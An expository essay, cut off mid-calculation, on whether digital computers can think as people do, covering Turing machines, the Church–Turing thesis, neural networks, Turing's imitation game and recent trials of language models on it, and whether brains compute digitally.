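# Can Digital Computers Think as People Do? The Claim That Computation Differs in Kind from Human Thought

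## What it means to say that thought is not computation

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a form of computation. On this view, people reason, perceive and decide because their brains carry out the same general sort of operations as a computer. Many philosophers and scientists reject this, and some go further, holding that human thought differs in kind from computation, so that no digital computer could think as people do, no matter how fast it ran or how much it had learned. In support, they have pointed to quite different features of the mind: the continuous change of living tissue, the insight of mathematicians, quantum indeterminacy, the grasp of meaning, practical skill, and the ability to find new uses for old things.

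All these arguments depend on a notion of computation that mathematicians defined precisely in the 1930s. Much of the disagreement comes from people having different machines in mind.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that someone can follow without judgement, such as the procedure for long multiplication. Logicians also use the term "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls a method effective if (1) its instructions are exact and finite in number, (2) they produce the result in finitely many steps when followed without error, (3) a person could carry them out with only paper and pencil, and (4) doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. The fourth condition is the most important, but it is vague.

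In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) made the idea of computation precise by describing a machine so simple that none of its steps requires ingenuity. He modeled it on a person doing sums. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol the head writes, which way it moves by one square, and which state the machine enters next, which may be the same one.

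The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a four-state example that adds two whole numbers. A block of ones stands for each number, with one more 1 than the number itself (so 11 stands for 1, and 111 for 2), and a single 0 separates the blocks. These are all its rules, with the states relabelled A to D:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
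| A | (never arises) | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 0, move right, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | (never arises) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state A on the leftmost square of the tape 11011.

| Step | State | Square scanned | Symbol found | Tape afterwards |
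|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | first | 1 | 01011 |
| 2 | B | second | 1 | 01011 |
| 3 | B | third | 0 | 01111 |
| 4 | C | fourth | 1 | 01111 |
| 5 | C | third | 1 | 01111 |
| 6 | C | second | 1 | 01111 |
| 7 | C | first | 0 | 01111 |
| 8 | D | second | 1 | 00111 |

Three ones remain, which stand for 2. The procedure erases a 1 at the left, fills the gap between the blocks, then comes back and erases one more. The same four rows can add any two whole numbers. But the rows contain no reference to addition, and the ones stand for numbers only because people have agreed to read them that way.

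Turing's definition sets no limit on the length of the tape or on the time a calculation may take. So if no Turing machine can solve a problem, a bigger computer of the ordinary sort won't solve it either.

### One machine that imitates the others

A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can be written on another machine's tape. Turing devised a code for this, which turns the table of a small machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever into a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. He then described a universal machine, which reads the coded table of any other Turing machine and produces the same results as that machine would.

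Ordinary computers are universal in this sense until they run out of time or memory. A phone can run a chess program, a weather model and a neural network without changes to its hardware. The brand and design of a digital computer therefore make no difference to what it can compute in principle. In the debate about minds, this means an argument that one such machine could never compute some function applies to all of them.

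Even a universal machine can't compute every function. One can put all Turing machines in a numbered list, but there are too many functions on whole numbers to list, so most of these functions have no Turing machine that computes them. Turing also showed that no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

### Two theses with one name

The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent definition, also in 1936. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following an algorithm. Most logicians accept it because no one has found a counterexample, and because several definitions of calculation that looked very different turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved mathematically, since the arguments for it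 ultimately rest on intuition about what working by rote involves.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is a much bigger claim. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. In *Physical Computability Theses*, the philosophers Copeland and Shagrir distinguish a modest form from a bold one. According to the modest form, a Turing machine could compute any function that a physical computing system computes. According to the bold form, a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system, whether or not it is a computer, to any desired accuracy.

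The bold claim does not follow from the original thesis, because that thesis and all the evidence for it concern only what a person can do by rote. Whether a Turing machine can simulate a thunderstorm, or anything else in nature, depends on the laws of physics. Copeland and Shagrir discuss several ways in which those laws might make the physical thesis false. Church showed in 1940 that no algorithm generates a truly random infinite sequence, so a physical source of unlimited randomness might be a counterexample. Continuous quantities might also be a problem, since most real numbers have no finite description to put on a tape, though asking for approximation instead of perfect simulation removes much of that difficulty. The most exotic proposal places a computer near a rotating black hole, where an endless calculation could fit inside one hour of an observer's time. Copeland and Shagrir conclude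 that the modest and bold forms are both open empirical hypotheses. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) attaches a separate thesis to each physical theory, and some of these may be true and others false.

People still infer one thesis from the other, a mistake the philosopher Jack Copeland named the Church–Turing fallacy. They suppose that because brains are mechanisms and the Church–Turing thesis is true, thinking must be computation, or at least something a Turing machine can simulate. The mistake is easy to make. The Brains Blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* records the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's astonishment at finding it in an encyclopedia article under his own name.

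Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, adds that even a true physical thesis would give computationalism little support. The bold form applies to brains, rivers and planets alike, so it can't explain what is special about minds, which is what computationalists want to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* also distinguishes being a computer from being something a computer can model.

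Even if the black-hole computer were possible and the physical thesis false, critics of computationalism could not conclude from this that brains do anything a Turing machine can't. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have access to such exotic resources.

### Digital, symbolic and trained

A digital system has separate, countable states, so we can describe it as passing from one definite state to the next. In an analogue system, the relevant quantities vary continuously, as the level of mercury does in a thermometer. A symbolic program is one in which people have written the symbols and the rules for handling them, such as tax software with a line of code for each allowance. Symbolic programs normally run on digital machines, but many programs that run on digital machines are not symbolic, including the language models at the centre of the current debate.

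A language model is a trained network. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the products along with one further number (a bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.4 and 0.1, and a bias of −0.1:

(0.4 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) − 0.1 = 0.5

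The sum is positive, so the output is 0.5. Suppose the right answer for these inputs is 1, which makes the error 0.5. A standard rule adds to each weight the product of the error, that weight's input and a small constant, say 0.1. The weights become 0.45 and 0.2. The bias, which counts as a weight on a constant input of 1, becomes −0.05. The same inputs now give 0.8, and another round of correction gives 0.92. The final weights come from the examples and the correction rule, without anyone choosing them.

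Large networks have many layers of such units, and backpropagation, a method from calculus, works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. In a language model, the inputs are codes for pieces of text, or tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the right answer is the token that came next in a real text. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat sat on the", and the text continues with "mat", the correction raises that probability a little. To produce text, the system picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which alters the same weights, and hold the weights fixed while people use it. Lin also warns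 that next-token prediction does not fully describe a finished product, which may run searches, call other programs and feed the results back in.

All of this is still computation in Turing's sense. Every step multiplies, adds or compares numbers with finitely many digits. A clerk with enough paper and time could work through it without any insight and without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with cats. The correction rule is an algorithm too, but nobody wrote any rules about cats, mats or grammar. So the old complaint that a computer only follows the rules its programmers gave it is true of a trained network's arithmetic, but not of most of the behaviour that interests people.

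Many systems draw the next token at random from the probabilities. Programs usually take their random-looking numbers from an algorithm, so the process is still computation. This is less clear when the numbers come from a truly random source. Copeland and Shagrir disagree with each other about whether a digital computer attached to such a source computes the resulting sequence.

### Differences in kind, and three ways to match a person

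A difference in kind is one that no increase in speed, memory, data or training would remove. A chess program that loses because it looks only three moves ahead differs from its opponent in degree. There is a difference in kind between the problems Turing machines can decide and those they can't, such as Turing's printing problem. The increase in speed must be finite, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the step before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two "moments" and solves a problem that no ordinary Turing machine can.

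"No computer could match a person" is also ambiguous, since a machine might match a person in performance, in process or in understanding.

A computer matches people in performance if it gets results as good as theirs on the same tasks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of this kind. Performance is the easiest of the three to check, though a single test shows less than it seems to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails a reasoning test because it can't answer in the required format, even though its internal probabilities favour the right answer.

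A computer matches human thought in process only if it gets its results in the way a person does. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by entirely different steps, and universality guarantees only that the order will be the same. There is already evidence that trained networks can match human performance through a different process. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments on language tasks in which models match human scores, and exceed them on grammatical agreement, while representing language very differently from people.

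Understanding is a grasp of what symbols or actions mean, beyond producing the right ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the word has no agreed, rigorous definition, and on some accounts, whether a model understands depends on whether it has suitable internal representations of the world. Showing that a network works differently from a brain doesn't prove that it lacks understanding unless the human process is the only way to understand, which needs its own argument. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call it "anthropocentric bias" to dismiss a capacity because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

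### What an argument for a difference in kind must show

An argument that digital machines cannot think because they lack some feature of human thought needs three premises: that people have the feature, that digital systems cannot have it, and that thinking requires it.

Arguments can fail at any of these points. Turing proved that no Turing machine solves the printing problem in every case, but nobody has shown that people can, so the proof alone doesn't separate people from machines. People certainly learn from experience, and thinking may well require it. The neuron above shows that machines can learn too, though a critic who had seen only hand-written programs might have thought them inherently unable to. Brains contain living cells, which digital chips lack, but whether thinking needs them is an open question. The answer may depend on which kind of match is meant, since a machine without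 cells could hardly match every detail of the human process but might still match the performance.

The word "must" makes the premise about digital systems a claim of necessity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to conscious machines partly by their force. Some deny that consciousness is a matter of computation but leave open that a digital machine might have it anyway. Others point to serious practical obstacles, and only some would make digital consciousness strictly impossible. Consciousness is a narrower subject than thinking, but the same distinctions apply to both, so even a huge practical obstacle to machine thought would not establish a difference in kind.

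### Four targets

It also matters what the argument is an argument against. Critics of "computers" have had at least four targets in view.

Some arguments concern hand-written rules. One is that no programmer could ever write down everything a person knows about kitchens. This is an objection to symbolic programs, but not to a neural network that learned about kitchens from examples, unless the critic can show that training can't capture all of that knowledge either.

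An argument against discrete states is broader, and applies to a trained network on a digital chip as much as to tax software, because both move between separate states. It would not apply to the same network built from analogue circuits, so someone who makes this argument may not object to artificial minds as such.

The most ambitious arguments are that no machine can think as people do if a Turing machine could reproduce its behaviour, which excludes some analogue machines as well as digital computers. These arguments are also the most open to objection. If the bold physical thesis is true, the behaviour of a brain is itself computable, so anyone who says that human performance goes beyond the computable has to deny the thesis. A critic who claims only that computers lack understanding can accept the thesis and say that a perfect simulation would behave like a person without understanding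 anything.

The remaining possibility is that the claim is about everything that is not alive or embodied. These are different conditions, since a robot controlled by a trained network has a body but is not alive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing machine consciousness, separates the two by treating an organism's functions and its coupling with its environment as different levels of description. Someone who thinks only the coupling matters should be open to the possibility that the robot thinks.

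Arguments often apply to one of these targets when their defenders mean another. The computer scientist Gershenson (2011), in *Are Minds Computable?*, replying to the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, argued that universal Turing machines cannot compute minds. Such a machine is closed, since its starting tape determines everything that follows, and it must halt before it gives a result, whereas a mind constantly takes in new information and never finishes. This is a fair description of the textbook machine. But Gershenson also points out that ordinary computers accept input while they run and need not halt. The objection therefore applies to a particular mathematical model of computing rather than to digital computers, and it gives no reason to look for new hardware.

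In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they are materialists and don't claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They say speed and hardware have nothing to do with it. Their argument is that computers run models, and no one can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in an open environment. They reply to critics that the physical thesis guarantees a simulation only to someone who already has the equations and the starting state.

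That is a good reply to the physical thesis, but it also shifts the argument from everything computable to every model that people could build. A machine that matched people in performance would not obviously need a model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, and cite how drugs or partial damage disrupt that behaviour. Such cases show that a human brain needs most of its parts, but a differently built system might not need the same ones.

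## Descartes, Lovelace, Turing and the first critics of thinking machines

### Two signs of a mere machine

The claim that machines can't think as people do is about three centuries older than the electronic computer. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes held that animals are machines, and that nobody could tell a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one. He thought a mechanical person could be distinguished from a real one in two ways.

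Descartes argued that speech and action would each distinguish a machine from a person. He allowed that a machine might utter words, even words that fit what someone does to it, such as a cry of pain when touched in a particular place. But it could not arrange words in new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. A machine might also do some things better than anyone, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" because it serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action.

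Descartes wrote that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough different arrangements for all the occasions of life, which in the language of his day meant impossible in practice. So his argument from action is about how many parts a machine would need, which is a matter of degree, although he had separate reasons for thinking the mind immaterial. The argument also assumes that every new kind of action needs a new mechanism. Turing's universal machine is a counterexample, since its parts stay the same whichever table of rules it follows. Descartes could still have replied that no table of rules would cover every situation.

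Ada Lovelace raised a different doubt, about a general-purpose machine. The mathematician Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that used wheels and punched cards, but he never completed it. In notes on the design published in 1843, Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As she described it, the engine had the breadth that Descartes thought impossible for a machine, but all its ideas came from the person who programmed it.

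### Manchester in 1949

These doubts became urgent in Manchester, where engineers had a stored-program computer running by 1948 and Turing joined the project that autumn. In his Lister Oration of June 1949, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that such machines were not equal to a mind (Jefferson, 1949). He required that a machine write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He also required that it form concepts and find its own words for them, or he would consider it only a cleverer parrot. Turing told *The Times* that the sonnet was perhaps an unfair comparison, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet by a machine.

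That October, the university's philosophy department held a discussion on the mind and the computing machine, and rough notes of it survive. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued that meaning lies outside any formal system, and that one can specify a machine completely but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, doubted that logic could settle the matter. He thought the real issue was whether a machine could do anything radically new, and that only experiments would answer that.

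Turing's reply is fair up to a point, since failing to find a system's rules is poor evidence that it has none. But Polanyi's claim was about what anyone could specify in principle, and Turing had no specification to offer. Newman's position has held up best of the three because he said what to look for.

### The imitation game

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he argued, one could find it with an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's part, and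 the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

Typed answers keep physical differences out of the contest. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, any more than one would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions could still cover almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the answer given for the sum is 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing expected a good machine player to make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

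Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that it would lose the imitation game. Losing therefore proves little. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland concludes that Turing was offering a criterion of thinking rather than a definition, meaning that success may be enough to establish thought without being necessary for it. The dispute is over whether a good enough performance does establish thought.

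Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. That capacity is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine. He thought that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, point out that the 70% figure, which many later writers took as a pass mark, was only a prediction, and that Turing's standard for the game was how often interrogators identify the players correctly when they are a man and a woman.

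### Three objections and Turing's replies

Turing answered nine objections, including one based on telepathy, which he took seriously enough to suggest a "telepathy-proof room". Large debates have grown from three others, which were based on the continuity of the nervous system, Gödel's theorem and the informality of human behaviour.

Turing took his example of the objection from consciousness from Jefferson's oration. He replied that Jefferson's demand, taken strictly, means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that any other person thinks, which is solipsism. People avoid this conclusion through "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game as a test rather than become a solipsist. He also imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends the first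 line of its sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The machine says that "a spring day" would not scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

The examination is a good answer to the suspicion that the machine is playing back a recording. The threat of solipsism is less convincing. Jefferson can doubt that a machine has feelings without doubting that other people do, because other people have brains, bodies and upbringings like his own, so their behaviour isn't his only evidence. A machine's conversation is therefore weaker evidence of feeling than a person's, but to prove his case Jefferson would still have to show that thinking requires feeling.

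The objections from disabilities all have the form "you will never make a machine do X". Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He thought people reached these conclusions by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, were built for one purpose and had almost no memory.

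Turing answered the objection that machines can't make mistakes by separating mechanical faults from false conclusions. An idealised machine has no mechanical faults by definition, but it can still print a false equation or draw a wrong conclusion when it generalises from evidence. He also argued that a machine could be the subject of its own thought, since it could help to write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure.

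Turing's general diagnosis was right, most clearly about learning from experience, but some of his particular replies are too quick. He equated lack of variety in behaviour with lack of storage, but a vast memory full of tax tables would not make a machine versatile. His self-modifying program is its own subject matter only in a thin sense, which would not satisfy a critic who meant self-awareness. He suspected that many of these critics were really arguing from consciousness, since they were rarely satisfied when someone described a method by which a machine could do what they said it couldn't. He seems right about falling in love but not about using words properly, since we can check whether a machine does that.

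Turing's replies to Lovelace vary a good deal in quality. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had observed in 1949 that her remark did not rule out machines that learn. Turing said she had seen no reason to think the engine could learn. He added that the engine was universal, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine that could learn.

Next he took up the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, usually because he had calculated carelessly. This is a weak reply, since a loaded die can also surprise a careless gambler. His better point was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Working out those consequences can produce something that nobody knew, not even the person who wrote the program.

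A defender of Lovelace may answer that this is still the programmer's idea, worked out further. Turing's best response is that one could say the same of people. Nobody can be certain that their original work didn't grow out of what a teacher taught them, or come from following well-known general principles. If that origin doesn't disqualify a person's work, it is hard to see why it should disqualify a machine's. Lovelace's remaining phrase, "know how to order it", does not fit trained networks.

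### Educating a child machine

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he had a plan. He estimated that about sixty people, each working at his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, might write a program for the game in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

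The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It would go faster than evolution because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could choose a suitable mutation.

Teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without reference to feelings. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. But such signals carry little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. So the machine would also need to take instruction in some language. Turing reported teaching a few things to one such machine, but he didn't consider the experiment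 a success because his teaching methods were too unorthodox.

Training a neural network resembles this plan, most obviously in how little the designers write by hand. Turing also addressed a puzzle that still confuses people: how a machine's rules can change if they already determine everything it will do. He answered that some rules stay fixed while lesser ones change. In a network, the correction rule stays fixed while the weights change. Backpropagation traces errors to individual weights, roughly as Turing wanted the experimenter to trace a weakness to its cause, and people's ratings of a language model's replies act as rewards. He also predicted that the teacher would be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, and that learned behaviour would be fallible.

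The education itself is much less like a child's. Next-token prediction avoids the trouble with the poem, because the text always contains the right answer, but it takes far more text than any child hears. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. One of the two routes he recommended was to give it good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Trained networks therefore support his claim that machines can gain abilities nobody programmed into them, but are poor evidence that machines gain them as children do.

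### On the radio in 1952

In January 1952, Turing, Jefferson and Newman continued the argument in a BBC radio discussion chaired by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing described a simpler version of the game, in which a jury questions a single hidden contestant. Temtsin and colleagues report that he wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, and that he expected success to be "at least 100 years" away. This forecast was much more cautious than his 1950 one, although the earlier forecast was for a much easier standard.

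Jefferson still held that human thinking is inseparable from emotion and bodily need, and that even worrying about earning a living affects it, whereas a machine has no environment to worry about. Braithwaite, who was less hostile, asked whether a machine that learned would need something like appetites to determine what it paid attention to. This version of Jefferson's point is more useful because it gives engineers a requirement they can try to meet.

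Newman worried about how long a computer would take. In an exchange that Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper, Newman remarked that one could spend an hour or two writing a routine to analyse every possible game of chess, but would then have to wait billions of years for the best move. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

Copeland uses this exchange to answer a famous objection to the imitation game. In 1956 the American computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a table of replies to every possible conversation of a given length. It would win by looking up its answers, and presumably it would not be thinking. Copeland replies that such a machine is possible only in a world very unlike ours. The size of the table supports him, since an alphabet of just 30 characters allows about 10⁴⁴³ different messages of 300 characters.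 The objection would refute the game as a definition of thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible world, but it doesn't refute the game as a practical test in this one. It also shows that how a machine produces its answers can matter to whether it thinks, even when the answers are perfect.

### Language models play the game

No machine met Turing's forecast by 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. But they had used the 70% figure from his forecast as the pass mark, and the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving.

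The strongest evidence comes from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists in San Diego. They reported two trials with a five-minute limit in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a third trial of 15 minutes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In the five-minute trials, 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen, then chose which one was human. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with hand-written rules.

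Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information about the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figures are the percentages of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, and random guessing would give 50%.

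| Machine | Persona? | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28 | 42 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | no | 17 | 25 |
| ELIZA | (rules) | 18 | 27 |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games overall when it used the persona, and in 36% when it didn't. Even without the persona, the result met Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, since they were right in 64% of games. His date was about 25 years too early, and his storage estimate of 10⁹ binary digits was far too low. At 16 bits per weight, the LLaMa model's 405 billion weights take up about 6,500 times that much.

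The persona matters a great deal, but it is less clear what objection this supports. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and Turing asked only whether some imaginable computer would do well with a suitable program. A persona is legitimate by that standard, though it means that people supplied part of the skill. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The human witnesses had no such coaching and might have done better if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

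GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model, had done badly in a stricter trial by Temtsin and colleagues. They set no time limit and also ran Turing's original game as a benchmark, with 37 games of each kind. Interrogators identified the man in 43% of games and GPT-4-Turbo in 97%. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes, but the models' later success probably owes more to the models and their instructions than to the short time limit. In the 15-minute trial by Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Temtsin and colleagues had told their model to use formal language and keep to two sentences, unlike the way students usually chat.

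These trials test only a narrow part of whether machines can match human performance. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often justified their verdicts by a witness's style, and some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the game tests humanlikeness more than intelligence. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, so a machine can seem human more often than real people do. The results don't show whether the models arrive at their replies as people do, and Jefferson could accept all of them and still demand feeling. Ordinary conversation with a language model does refute Descartes's claim that no machine could give fitting answers to whatever people said to it. But it doesn't address his test of action, because it involves only words.

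Later trials have changed the conditions of the game. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran it in Finland, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges ended with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. This met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, though 36 games were too few to rule out a moderate difference. Speech is harder to fake than text, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the most convincing artificial speaker in English for a person 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real people. Turing had ruled out voices for this reason, so the result counts against the machines' voices and manner of speaking more than their intellect.

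Someone the interrogator knows is also harder to imitate. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate one of the team using ten years of private messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. The interrogators preferred the system to a human friend doing the same impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred the real person to the system in 13 of 20. Either result could easily be due to chance.

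## Continuous brains and discrete machines

One objection that Turing answered in 1950 came from physiology. The nervous system varies continuously. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane can take any value within a range, and the cell can fire at any moment. A digital machine moves between separate states, so according to the objection it cannot reproduce what a nervous system does.

Turing accepted that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", and that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He denied only that an interrogator in the imitation game could take advantage of the difference between a brain and such a machine.

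Turing's example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities and so gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer can't predict exactly what a given analyser will answer when asked for the value of π. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. These answers average 3.1406, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

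This is a good reply about performance, as long as the details the computer leaves out don't matter. A critic can say that these details, which are only errors in the analyser, might be part of the thought in the brain.

Turing also observed that, strictly speaking, discrete machines don't exist, because "everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through intermediate positions, which people ignore because they make no difference to the light. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously. So the question is which differences in a brain affect what it does next.

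### What kind of signal a nerve carries

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, left an unfinished set of lectures on this subject, *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He thought the nervous system looked digital at first sight. A neuron either sends an impulse along its fibre or doesn't, and the impulse is much the same whatever caused it: about 50 millivolts, lasting about a millisecond. One can read an impulse as 1 and its absence as 0.

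Looking closely, von Neumann found that the nervous system mixes digital and analogue processes. Nerve impulses can make a muscle contract or trigger the release of a chemical. These changes are continuous, and receptors inside the body can respond to them with new impulses, so a single process may pass from digital to analogue and back several times.

The impulses also carry numbers as a continuous quantity, their frequency. A stronger stimulus produces more impulses per second, usually between 50 and 200. Von Neumann estimated that this code is precise to only two or three decimal places, whereas the computers of his day worked to ten or twelve. The code gives up precision for reliability. Losing one impulse in a hundred changes the number by only 1%, while losing one digit can turn a written number into nonsense. Since errors grow over a long calculation, he concluded that the brain must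 work in fewer successive steps than ordinary mathematics does.

*Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), by Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, argues that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue. Digital computation works on strings of digits and analogue computation on continuous signals. A train of impulses, or spikes, is graded like a continuous signal but consists of separate events. Piccinini (2021), in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, explains that neural computation depends on how often the spikes come or exactly when. Digits occupy successive places in a string, with nothing in between, whereas a spike that comes a fraction of a millisecond later may count as a different signal. Piccinini concludes that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematics.

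Piccinini writes in *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* that he knows of no refutation, and that informed writers more or less agree that neural computation in general isn't digital. The philosopher Corey Maley prefers to call the brain an analogue computer in *Toward Analog Neural Computation*. They disagree partly about what "analogue" means, since Piccinini accepts Maley's main conclusion given Maley's definition of the word.

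If Piccinini is right, the brain is not literally a digital computer. But he still counts neural processes as computations in a broad sense, and his argument doesn't rule out a digital computer imitating them. A compact disc, for comparison, stores the continuous sound of a violin as a list of numbers, and few listeners notice anything missing.

### How much a noisy signal can hold

The disc works because a real signal holds only a finite amount of usable information. Every physical signal contains noise, for example from the random motion of charged particles, and this noise hides small differences. Without it, a voltage that could take any value with perfect precision could hold an endless string of digits.

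Claude Shannon worked out the limit in the 1940s. For a signal of limited power with the standard bell-curve kind of noise, the most that one sample (one measurement of the signal) can convey is

½ × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power) bits.

Take a signal whose amplitude is 100 times that of its noise. Power goes with the square of amplitude, so the power ratio is 10,000:

½ × log₂(10,001) ≈ 6.64 bits.

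This is enough to distinguish about 100 levels, or two decimal places of precision, which is the lower end of von Neumann's estimate for nerves. Noise ten times weaker would allow about 10 bits.

Continuous time adds less than one might expect. If a signal contains no frequencies above 1,000 cycles a second (a bandwidth of 1 kHz), then 2,000 evenly spaced samples per second determine it completely. Its capacity is therefore at most

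2,000 × 6.64 ≈ 13,300 bits a second,

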